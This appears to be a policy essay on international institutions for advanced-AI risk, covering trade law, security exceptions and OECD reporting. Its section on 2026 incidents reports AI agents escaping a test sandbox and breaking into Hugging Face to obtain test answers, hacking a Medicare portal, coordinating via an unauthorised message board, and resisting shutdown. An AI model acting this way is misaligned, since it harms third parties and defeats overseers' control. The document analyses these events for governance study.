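# International institutions for managing catastrophic and misuse risks from advanced AI

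## Why severe AI risks are said to need international institutions

International institutions for managing risks from advanced AI are bodies, treaties and standing arrangements through which several states would set rules for the most capable AI systems, check that developers follow them, or respond when something goes wrong. Most exist only as proposals. *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, counted forty-nine of them. The institutions would deal with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. These systems write software, reason about chemistry and biology, and, when run as "agents", carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves.

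The proposals address misuse, catastrophic accidents and loss of control. Misuse means that a person, group or state deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. For example, an attacker could have a model search a power company's software for flaws and then write malware to exploit them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists such cyberweapons among the dangers, along with systems that can reinvent dangerous chemicals.

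In a catastrophic accident, nobody intends the harm. For example, an AI system balancing the load on a continental electricity grid might cut power to several countries at once when it meets a mix of weather and equipment failures unlike anything in its training. Ho and colleagues expect people to be more tempted to use AI in such high-stakes roles as it becomes more capable, while making it behave as intended in new circumstances may get harder.

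Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Rudaw reported that scientists advising the United Nations found that some systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down. If a system kept resisting successfully, that would be a full loss of control. Le Poidevin, writing for Reuters in July 2026, quoted one of those scientists, Yoshua Bengio, as saying that science cannot currently rule out a catastrophe, whether caused by an AI system itself or by people using one with bad intentions. Limits on who may use a model can reduce misuse, but they do not stop a company from losing control of its own model before any customer uses it.

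### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its servers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described a campaign that an autonomous agent system had run from start to finish. Over a weekend the intruder stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. The company shut it out, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. At that point it did not know whose model was responsible.

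Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, and OpenAI had been running them on ExploitGym, an internal test of hacking skill. For the test, the company had reduced the models' tendency to refuse, left off the filters that guard its public products, and confined the models to an environment without direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in software that linked this environment to the outside, reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions, and broke in to get them. They also used accounts on four other services. A Reuters story listed in the AI Incident Database describes another victim, a customer of the technology company Modal Labs. The UN's scientific panel later described agents that had coordinated through an unauthorised message board,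 according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

The incident comes closest to a brief, small-scale loss of control. The models acted against their operators' intentions, but staff at both companies noticed, and Hugging Face stopped them. It was not misuse. The Record reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and OpenAI said the models were fixed on a narrow testing goal.

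A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government system, and Australian authorities learned of it only in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

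OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Agency staff saw the email a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, heard on 19 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the breach publicly in New York on 23 September.

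The damage was slight. OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and called the breach a new kind of cyber incident and part of "an emerging global challenge".

Australian law did little to settle the matter. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a journalist asked Albanese at a press conference on 10 November whether OpenAI had avoided criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law. He did not answer directly. He and his ministers announced plans for a dedicated regulator, penalties for companies that fail to report cyber incidents rapidly or refuse independent checks, and changes to the criminal law. The government accepted a recommendation to consider a new offence for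 companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models.

The government's own inquiry, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. It also advised Australia to keep encouraging frontier companies to set up research and training there, to "maximise leverage" over them. A state that hosts little of a company's work has little bargaining power over it, and even a complete Australian statute would have had to govern conduct abroad. The rule most likely to have prevented the breach would have governed how OpenAI contains and monitors its agents during tests, and the obvious place to make such a rule is the United States, where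 OpenAI has its headquarters.

### The argument for acting across borders

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people outside the decision that caused it. The Medicare breach was a small example, because an American company ran the test and an Australian agency had to deal with the consequences. Ho and colleagues argue more generally that a state's own regulation may fail to protect even its own citizens, because people can use AI products from almost anywhere, and misuse and accidents have effects abroad.

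Models can also spread across borders, because a trained model is a file of weights, the numerical parameters set by training. The developer of a closed model keeps that file on its own servers and can refuse requests, whereas anyone can download, copy and run the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. When Hugging Face analysed the attack in July, it first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the material because they could not distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines, where no outside filter applied. A criminal could do the same, so one country's ban on releasing a dangerous model would achieve little if a developer elsewhere released an equivalent one.

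Training is harder to move or hide than a finished model because it needs compute, the processing power supplied mostly by specialised chips in data centres. A training run is usually measured by its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Many proposals set their limits in FLOP because inspectors can count the chips.

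The cost barrier falls over time, however. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance drops about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a system that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years and $100,000 in six. Part of the drop comes from better algorithms, which need fewer operations for the same result, so a fixed limit on training FLOP would allow steadily more capable systems.

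A state that restrains its own developers in the hope that others follow would bear the whole cost and receive only a fraction of the benefit. In a simple economic model, restraint costs a state *c* and reduces the danger to each of *n* states by an amount worth *b*. A state gains from acting alone only if *b* is greater than *c*, but the group gains whenever *nb* is greater than *c*. With ten states, a cost of 5 and a benefit of 1 to each, one state's restraint is worth 10 to the group and costs 5, yet no state will act alone. If all ten restrain their developers, each ends up with 10 − 5 = 5. A state that cheats while the other nine comply bears no cost and gets 9. The ten therefore need both an agreement and verification, which means methods for checking that the others are keeping the agreement.

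Competition adds to *c*, because a government that slows its own companies may give a rival an economic or military lead. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that opponents of AI regulation already cited national competitiveness, and expected this pressure to grow as AI advanced. They propose an agreement with monitoring, but concede that adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be "highly difficult".

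### Whether a few states could do it alone

A sceptic could use the same model to question the need for international institutions. If a catastrophe would strike the developer's own country first and hardest, *b* may exceed *c* for that country alone, and restraint would be in its own interest. Few states host frontier developers, so good national laws in those states might address most of the risk without a new international body.

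*International AI Institutions* describes several approaches that avoid new organisations. A state can regulate at home and rely on the effects abroad. Export controls on advanced chips work this way because everyone depends on a few points in the supply chain. So does the "Brussels effect", in which companies apply European Union rules worldwide because keeping a separate version for Europe costs more. Some lawyers hold that existing international law, such as the rules on when a state is responsible for harm, already covers AI, or that existing organisations could extend their work to include it. The review favours studying new institutions, but it warns that advocates often underestimate how strongly states now prefer to extend what they have.

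The Medicare case gives the sceptics a good deal of support. An American rule requiring developers to contain agents during tests and promptly warn foreign victims would have addressed nearly all of the problem. In the Hugging Face case, two companies and their advisers handled the emergency without an international organisation. These incidents are better evidence for regulating frontier developers in some way than for giving that job to an international body.

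The national answer would still leave Australia dependent on lawmakers in Washington who answer to American voters, and falling training costs would lengthen the list of states that need good laws. It also would not remove the rivalry between states that already host developers. The United States and China would each weigh restraint against what the other might do, and neither can resolve this problem through domestic law. The reply supports an agreement among a small number of states, at least to begin with, but leaves open how elaborate that agreement's institutions need to be.

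### Eight functions

Ho and colleagues first asked what work would have to be done internationally, then which organisation might do it. They listed eight functions and noted which bodies were already performing them. Several of the paper's eleven authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, two of the companies that such institutions would oversee.

| Function | What it involves | Who did it across borders in 2023, according to Ho and colleagues |
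|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Studying dangerous capabilities and unreliable behaviour, and finding ways to reduce them | Nobody yet; British and American plans were at an exploratory stage |
| Consensus on opportunities and risks | Giving governments a shared understanding of what AI can do and what could go wrong | The OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the G7 and the International Telecommunication Union |
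| Developing frontier AI | Building cutting-edge systems | Nobody |
| Access | Helping countries obtain such systems and the skills and infrastructure to use them | Nobody listed |
| Safety norms and standards | Writing guidelines for how to develop, deploy and regulate AI | The standards bodies ISO and IEC |
| Support for implementation | Helping regulators and developers apply the standards | Almost nobody |
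| Monitoring compliance | Carrying out audits and evaluations, and issuing certificates or licences | Almost nobody |
| Control of inputs | Managing or watching over models, compute and data | No joint body; the US, Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China |

Consensus-building has advanced most since then. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts in 2025, and the panel's findings inform a Global Dialogue on AI Governance that opened in Geneva in July 2026. *AI explained* from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory. Standards have multiplied but are not coordinated. UN India's *AI explained* reports that the more than 40 governance frameworks and ethical guidelines worldwide remain inconsistent and are rarely tested for effectiveness.

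Monitoring is still limited. According to the same UN explainer, developers do many of the safety assessments of their own systems. National institutes do some testing. OpenAI's account of the July incident cites work by Britain's AI Security Institute on how long models can sustain a cyber operation. After the incident, OpenAI also engaged two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved. This scrutiny was useful, but it was at the company's invitation. Control of inputs remains with national governments.

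Ho and colleagues sorted the eight functions into four possible organisations and attached a doubt to each:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, but politics could capture it.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Its rules might lag behind the technology.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop and share advanced systems, and would have to avoid spreading dangerous abilities along with useful ones.
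- An AI Safety Project would pool researchers and compute. It might not get access to the models it needed, and it could draw safety staff away from the companies where they are most useful.

The list has no separate entry for quickly telling another government that something has gone wrong, a task that mattered greatly in 2026. *International AI Institutions* comes closer, with a separate category for emergency response. The proposals it reviews include a 2023 plan by Mulgan and others for a Global AI Observatory, which would have kept a standardised worldwide database of AI incidents.

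### Treaties, declarations and agencies

States can carry out any of these functions through different legal forms. A treaty is a written agreement that binds its member states under international law. It may contain exact prohibitions, or only general aims that later agreements fill in. A voluntary declaration is a political promise that governments can sign quickly. Companies sometimes sign too. A signatory that ignores the declaration breaks no law and risks mainly embarrassment. An agency is a standing organisation with staff, a budget and a mandate, and states usually create one by treaty. Writers on AI most often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

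A treaty need not come with a strong agency. The Biological Weapons Convention has only an Implementation Support Unit, which *International AI Institutions* classes as a body with a limited mandate rather than a full organisation such as the World Trade Organization or the World Health Organization. The G7 and the G20 are looser still, since their governments meet and coordinate without a founding treaty. The review also describes a shift in US policy away from treaties and towards non-binding agreements. One reason is that the US constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty, while a president can sign a declaration without the Senate.

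## The World Trade Organization and the limits of trade law

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has 166 members, which use it to negotiate trade agreements, monitor one another's compliance and settle disputes. It opened in 1995, and its rules on goods go back to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947. Governments that would rather extend an existing organisation than build a new one have good reason to consider the WTO, because a member that wins a case can eventually get permission to retaliate against the loser, a remedy few other international bodies offer.

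WTO members make promises about market access, meaning permission to sell goods or services in another country. For goods, each member caps its tariffs and, with some exceptions, gives up import bans and quotas. For services, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) lets each member choose which sectors to open and on what terms. Members also promise not to discriminate. Under the "most favoured nation" rule, a member must treat every other member's products as well as it treats any other country's. Under "national treatment", it must treat imports no worse than its own products, although for services this applies only in sectors it has agreed to open.

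A government can also keep foreign goods out with technical rules, for example by requiring a plug that only local factories make. The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* therefore forbids technical regulations that restrict trade more than is necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, taking into account the risks of not achieving it. In practice, a government is likely to lose a dispute if the complaining country can name a less restrictive measure that would protect people equally well. A ban on a heater that catches fire would fail this test if requiring a cheap fuse would prevent the fires.

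### How a dispute proceeds

A complaining member first asks for consultations. If these fail, it asks the Dispute Settlement Body, on which all members sit, to set up a panel, usually of three people. The respondent can block the first panel request but not the second. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that the United States objected to Brazil's first panel request on 24 November 2026, two months after their consultations.

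A panel's report becomes binding when the members adopt it, which they do unless all of them, including the winner, object. The loser must then change the offending measure. If it does not, the winner may ask permission to suspend trade concessions, usually by raising tariffs, up to the value of the trade it is losing. Members gave the European Union this permission against the United States in a dispute over olives, according to the SUFE Academic Newsletter's *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*.

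Before a panel report is adopted, either side may appeal to the Appellate Body, which should have seven members but has none because the United States has blocked all appointments. According to the European Union's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026), the WTO has not guaranteed a binding two-stage process since 11 December 2019. At the November meeting Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the seats be filled, and the United States refused again. It accuses the Appellate Body of inventing rights and obligations, and counts 56 examples between 2000 and 2019.

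The Appellate Body has no judges to hear appeals, but a losing member can still file one. Members cannot adopt a report while an appeal is pending, so filing one blocks the ruling. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States did this in February 2026 after a panel had ruled on some of its tax credits. Some members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. Wider reform has stalled. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) records no meaningful outcome from the March 2026 ministerial conference in Yaoundé. In October, members were still discussing basic options, such as making panel reports final.

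### If a state bars a dangerous foreign model

Suppose New Zealand requires a general-purpose AI model to pass a test of whether it would help someone make a biological weapon before a company can offer it there. A South Korean developer's new model fails, so New Zealand bars it. South Korea complains to the WTO that the test is unfair.

Lachmann (2025), in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?*, counts only a handful of WTO decisions on the digital economy, all from before the Appellate Body stopped working. Any prediction of how the WTO would rule on AI measures therefore relies on legal texts and older cases.

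The parties would first argue about whether the model is a good or a service. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, treats the question as unresolved and argues that a general "goods" label is untenable. If New Zealanders use the model over the internet while it runs on the developer's servers, it looks like a service. South Korea's best claim would then depend on whether New Zealand has opened the relevant sector to suppliers abroad. Many governments made such commitments in the early 1990s, when they thought cross-border services barely mattered. According to *Data-Driven Platform as Service*, about 30 per cent of members' market-access commitments on such services have no limitations.

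If New Zealand did make a full commitment, the closest precedent would be Antigua and Barbuda's complaint against an American ban on online gambling. In 2005 the Appellate Body treated the ban as a quota of zero, which broke a US commitment to open the sector. It accepted that the ban was meant to protect public morals, but the United States still lost because it had not shown that it applied the ban equally to American companies taking remote bets on horse races. New Zealand would need to hold its own developers to the same test as Korean developers.

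If the model is built into a product such as a robot, the rules on goods and the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade apply. South Korea would propose milder measures, such as limiting access to vetted laboratories or filtering out questions about pathogens. This argument is serious if the model runs on the developer's servers, and New Zealand would have to show that users can bypass the filters. It is weak for an open-weight model, because users can run it without the filters. The size of the danger also helps New Zealand's case, because the agreement requires panels to consider the risks of failing to prevent it.

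New Zealand could also use the general exceptions in GATT Article XX and their counterparts for services, which excuse measures necessary to protect life and health or public morals. The article's opening words, as given in the WTO's *Analytical Index of the GATT*, require that the state not apply such measures as a cover for discrimination or protectionism. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld a French ban on asbestos against a Canadian complaint, and accepted that France could choose how much protection to give its people. *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* (2021), a chapter on AI and trade law, argues that even the public-morals exception could cover restrictions on AI that threatens national security or basic rights. It also suggests that an AI product that undermines such values may not be "like" a product that respects them, in which case treating the two differently would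 not be discrimination.

New Zealand would probably win if its test is sound and it applies the test evenly, but a country with a less carefully designed law might lose. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (Soprana, 2024) examines how the European Union's bans on certain AI systems, including those for social scoring, may conflict with the same rules.

### The security exception

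New Zealand might also invoke the security exception, which lets a state break trade rules to protect its essential security interests. For goods, this exception is GATT Article XXI, and the agreements on services and intellectual property contain near-copies of it (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025, *International Trade Law Through the Cases*). Article XXI(b) allows the invoking state to take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect those interests. The action must relate to nuclear materials or to arms and military supplies, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

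A commercial model that could help an amateur make a virus is neither nuclear material nor a military supply, so New Zealand would have to rely on the exception for emergencies. For decades no panel had to rule on what counts as an emergency or who decides. In September 2016 Ukraine complained about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to reach Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. Russia argued that once it had invoked Article XXI, the panel had no power to go further, and it offered no defence on the details. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued that no legal criteria existed for judging a state's view of its own security.

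The words "which it considers" in the security exception could let a state decide only whether its action is necessary, or also what its security interests are, or also whether the listed circumstances exist. In *Russia* (2019), a WTO panel rejected the last and widest reading. It reasoned that the circumstances are there to limit the state's discretion, and they would limit nothing if the state alone decided whether they existed. War and emergency are also facts that outsiders can check. The drafting history supported the panel's conclusion, since an American delegate had warned in 1947 that a looser clause "would permit anything under the sun".

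The panel let each state define its own essential security interests, but required it to do so in good faith and to explain them more fully the further the situation was from armed conflict. It described an emergency as armed conflict or the threat of it, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political and economic disputes do not qualify. Relations between Russia and Ukraine clearly did, and the panel ruled in Russia's favor.

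Under that ruling, New Zealand would struggle to invoke the exception, because it is on good terms with South Korea and a failed safety test is not a crisis between states. *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* is more optimistic that AI sanctions would qualify when the situation is serious enough. But its main examples, spying and the dispute over Hong Kong, involve governments already in conflict. The exception therefore depends more on how two governments get along than on how dangerous the model is. A state could more easily defend a ban on a rival's model than a ban on an ally's, even if both models gave the same instructions for making a virus.

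The United States wants to end such cases much earlier. It argues that the exception is self-judging, meaning that each state decides for itself whether the conditions are met. Its *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) asks members to adopt this as the official interpretation, under which a panel would only note that a state had invoked the exception.

*The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) compares this with an American paper from December 2024, which left the complainant a remedy called a non-violation claim. In such a claim, the complainant seeks a rebalancing because a measure has deprived it of benefits it could expect, without alleging that anyone broke a rule. South Korea might then get some compensation while the ban stayed in place. It is unclear whether the Trump administration still supports that remedy.

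Akin Gump's *The conundrum of the essential security exception* describes the United States as largely alone in holding this view. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR 2025) replies that many members took the same view in earlier decades. In practice the United States does not need to win the argument, because it can appeal a loss to the empty Appellate Body, as it did after panels rejected its security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium in December 2022. New Zealand could do the same if it lost, unless it had agreed with South Korea to use arbitration. Either way its ban would probably last for years, so trade law is a weak obstacle to a state that wants to keep a dangerous model out.

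### If a state keeps a dangerous model at home

Now suppose that a government laboratory in South Korea trains a model with the same dangerous abilities and runs it only on its own servers. The laboratory sells nothing. New Zealand learns of the project, fears a theft or an accident, and wants the project to stop.

GATT governs trade in goods, and no good has crossed a border or competed with an import. GATS governs measures that affect trade in services, but it excludes services that a government provides neither commercially nor in competition with anyone. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade limits the product rules governments can write but does not require them to write any, so South Korea complies despite having no safety rule. A non-violation claim also fails because New Zealand has lost no trade.

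Of the WTO's rules, those on subsidies come closest to constraining AI development. *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* argues that a government that gives its AI companies data may be granting a subsidy that other members can challenge, because the data has economic value, the companies get it on better terms than the market offers, and few outside the AI industry can use it. The complainant must also show that the subsidy harmed its trade, for example by letting the companies undercut foreign prices. A laboratory that sells nothing does not undercut foreign prices. Even against a commercial developer, a successful claim would only end the subsidy or lead to extra duties on the product, and the company could keep training the same model with its own money.

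The Medicare breach involved the same gap, since OpenAI was using its agent internally and not selling it to anyone in Australia. Australia had a serious grievance against the American company, but it would have had no trade claim against the United States even if the agent had taken every patient's records.

### The argument that trade institutions are inadequate

Sekine (2024), in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, writes that WTO rules are not suited to governing AI. *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO* calls them inadequate for AI's disruptions, focusing mainly on jobs. USTR, writing about economic security in general and without mentioning AI, asserts that the WTO has "no competence on security matters" and doubts that 166 members with very different values could discuss sensitive assessments in confidence.

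These papers are not about catastrophic risk. The argument that trade law is inadequate for managing such risk is largely an inference from the treaties and the WTO's record, and its five claims are not equally strong.

The weakest objection is that the WTO's purpose is trade and not safety. The agreement on technical barriers lists human health and safety and national security among its legitimate objectives, and the asbestos ruling shows that a safety ban can prevail over a trading partner's objections. The agreements permit members to protect safety but don't oblige them to, which members could change. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property already obliges them to give patents and copyright a minimum level of protection, and a similar agreement could set minimum safety standards for AI. The obstacle is political, since new agreements need consensus and, according to USTR, members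 "can barely negotiate new rules within the WTO's remit".

The claim that the WTO does not govern domestic development is much stronger. It matters most for loss of control, which can happen inside a company before it has sold anything. Other states could threaten to bar a careless country's products from their markets, but that threat is weak against a military laboratory with nothing to sell.

The WTO also has no inspectors. Its members report their own measures and question one another in committees. By late 2025, according to Lachmann, members had sent the committee on technical barriers more than 61,000 notifications of planned rules and raised 886 formal concerns about them. He counts 47 of these concerns as digital, covering subjects such as cybersecurity and AI. Azevedo (2025), in *From transparency to standards*, values the committee as a forum where governments can review each other's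 AI regulations before they take effect.

Lachmann is less hopeful. He finds that a significant number of the digital concerns do not lead to dialogue, especially on politically sensitive issues, and that China, the European Union and the United States are prominent in them. Some concerns come up at every meeting for five years or more without being resolved. The committee's review is also poorly suited to promoting safety, because governments use it to object to rules that burden their exporters and have little reason to object when a country has no rules. Nobody in the process can enter a data centre or test a model, and Article XXI(a) lets a member withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests.

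WTO remedies often come too late to prevent harm. Ukraine waited almost 31 months from its request for consultations to the panel's report. In urgent cases, such as those about perishable goods, a panel aims to report within three months, but the intrusion at Hugging Face took only a weekend. USTR makes the same complaint about ordinary trade, saying that "severe and irreversible harm to jobs, factories, and communities" came long before any resolution.

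WTO remedies are also too small for catastrophic harms because they are tied to lost trade. In the gambling case, Antigua asked to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, and the arbitrators allowed $21 million, their estimate of its lost trade. Suppose a model leaked because of a government's negligence and contributed to an epidemic that cost a neighbour $50 billion. Even if the neighbour could prove a breach of trade rules, and had lost $30 million in trade through it, it could retaliate by only about $30 million a year. Penalties can deter without arriving quickly, but only if they are large compared with what the offender gains, and a penalty equal to lost trade would seldom deter a state racing for a military lead.

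The last claim, that trade law exempts security matters, is only partly true under the 2019 ruling, since a panel may check whether an emergency exists. The exception is useful to a state that wants to keep dangerous models out, because it protects some safety measures from challenge. It is a weakness only if someone wants to use the WTO to make other states safer. A country that called its AI programme a matter of essential security could invoke the exception against any WTO rule that restricted the programme, and under the American reading nobody could question that claim.

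### Why trade law defers to the Security Council

Article XXI(c) also lets a member break trade rules "in pursuance of its obligations under the United Nations Charter" for international peace and security. The UN Security Council can bind all UN members, and their duties under the Charter take priority over those under other treaties. If the Council ordered every state to stop supplying a particular laboratory, a WTO member could cut off the trade without having to prove an emergency or show that no milder measure would work. The Council, rather than the WTO, would decide whether the danger was serious enough.

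The clause only gives permission, and it applies only after a security body has acted. It does not require the WTO to act on a danger or to bring one to the UN Security Council. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a binding order. The United States and China are both permanent members, so neither is likely to face such an order against its own developers.

*Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies*, written before any panel had considered Article XXI(c), argues that protecting human rights is itself an obligation under the UN Charter. On this broader reading, a state could rely on the clause to impose sanctions against abusive uses of AI without waiting for the Security Council. This is hard to accept because it would let each state judge its own sanctions, which would undo much of the limit that the 2019 panel found in Article XXI(b).

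### Source-code clauses and safety audits

Newer trade agreements could hinder AI safety more directly. Many forbid governments to demand a foreign company's source code, the instructions that programmers write. Negotiators wanted to stop states from making companies hand their secrets to local rivals in exchange for market access. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement, signed in 2018, bars its parties from requiring access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for importing, selling or using the software. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), from the same year, has a similar ban, but it covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure.

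Whether these clauses would block a safety audit depends on what the auditors need. They can test for biological misuse by questioning the model and grading its answers, without seeing any code. Some tests require the model's weights. These are numbers and seem to be neither source code nor an algorithm, which the North American agreement defines as a defined sequence of steps, though a developer could argue otherwise. But an auditor who wants to check how a company contains and monitors its agents may have to read the code that does it. The Medicare breach suggests such checks are worth having, but a rule that made them a condition of sale could violate the clauses.

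The exceptions help in some cases. The North American agreement lets a regulator or court demand code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against leaks. That wording covers an inquiry into an incident more clearly than a standing rule that every developer must submit its code before release, because the rule isn't aimed at a specific case. The CPTPP has no equivalent exception for regulators, although it lets a government require changes to code to comply with its laws. Both agreements also have general and security exceptions. The North American security exception omits GATT's list of circumstances, which brings it close to the self-judging clause that the United States wants at the WTO.

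The source-code clauses apply only to companies based in another member country, so they would not stop the United States from inspecting OpenAI's code, or China from inspecting its own developers' code. The United States is not in the CPTPP, so OpenAI could not easily use that agreement against an Australian regulator. Canada, Mexico and Japan have trade agreements with the United States that include source-code clauses, and would need to draft their audit rules more carefully.

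Critics see a wider pattern of trade negotiators restricting rules that governments may later need. Bot Populi's *What does trade have to do with AI regulation* objects to a clause on electronic authentication, arguing that governments must stay free to regulate authentication as AI brings new risks of fraud. The parties could fix the source code rules simply by adding an exception for safety evaluations before release, with the same protection against leaks that investigations already have.

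### What trade law could contribute

*Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* calls WTO law both a sword and a shield. The argument for the shield is more convincing, because the exceptions in WTO law give governments room to exclude dangerous AI. Subsidy law, the sword, can be used to punish unfair competition but does not make a dangerous model safer.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) proposes WTO dispute settlement as a model for AI governance, alongside nuclear, climate and health bodies, and credits it with binding arbitration and uniform enforcement. That description fits the system before December 2019 better than the system in 2026, because one powerful member disabled the appeals stage by blocking appointments to it. An AI tribunal whose judges needed unanimous approval would have the same weakness.

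International standards may be a more practical contribution. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where suitable ones exist, and it presumes that regulations which follow them for a safety purpose create no unnecessary obstacle to trade. If standards bodies agreed on a good test for biological misuse, a country that adopted it would be much less exposed to trade complaints, and developers would face one test instead of dozens. This would work most clearly for AI in physical products, and it would not affect countries that chose to have no test.

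Trade agreements between smaller groups could go further, because their members can create new obligations without the agreement of all 166 WTO members. Two countries could agree to require their developers to test frontier models before any use, including internal use, and to report serious incidents within days. The European Union has the most detailed AI law, but Sekine observes that it does not promote AI governance in its free trade or digital economy agreements. USTR prefers agreements among willing members, though it wants security kept out of the WTO. An agreement on testing and reporting would bind only its signatories, and it would need inspectors, which trade agreements do not normally provide.

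## Economic forums and the use of market access as a penalty

Governments have done much of their joint work on AI in forums built for economic policy. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, adopted AI principles in May 2019 as a recommendation that does not bind governments. A month later the G20, which also includes China, India and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. Under the OECD principles, AI systems should be robust, secure and safe. A 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

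Such forums can move quickly because, as *International AI Institutions* observes, their members already agree on a good deal. Their texts can also end up in binding law. The European Union's AI Act, for example, defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD does.

### The Hiroshima code and its reports

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 agreed a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima code. Its eleven actions for developers include testing whether a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or copy itself, and protecting the model's weights from theft. The G7 then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor who follows the code. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the resulting system opened on 7 February 2025 and takes reports from organisations that develop, provide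 or deploy advanced AI.

The OECD received 25 reports in the first round. Its *Inside AI risk management* counts another 31 between June and September 2026, after a simpler second version of the questionnaire came out. The questions cover seven themes, including how an organisation evaluates risks, secures its systems and handles incidents.

Participation is voluntary. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the companies that committed to the first round. When the OECD (2026) launched the second version of the framework, it listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report. The list included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Fayston Preparatory School, but not Google, Anthropic or the Chinese developer Z.ai.

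Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check only that an organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do "not assess or verify the substance". An organisation that reports falsely, or acts against what it reported, can be penalised by losing its listing on a web page, but someone other than the staff would have to discover the breach first.

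The reports do reveal gaps. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents, and 20 of those describe specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight of the 26 describe assessments that also cover the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the systems it connects to. The Medicare breach depended on those things. Organisations that volunteer to report are probably more careful than those that don't, so the true gap may be wider. The OECD can publish these figures, but it cannot require the other 18 organisations to carry out such assessments.

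### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The leaders are due to meet on 27 and 28 November (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026). At a parliamentary hearing a year before the summit, Burnham read from a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

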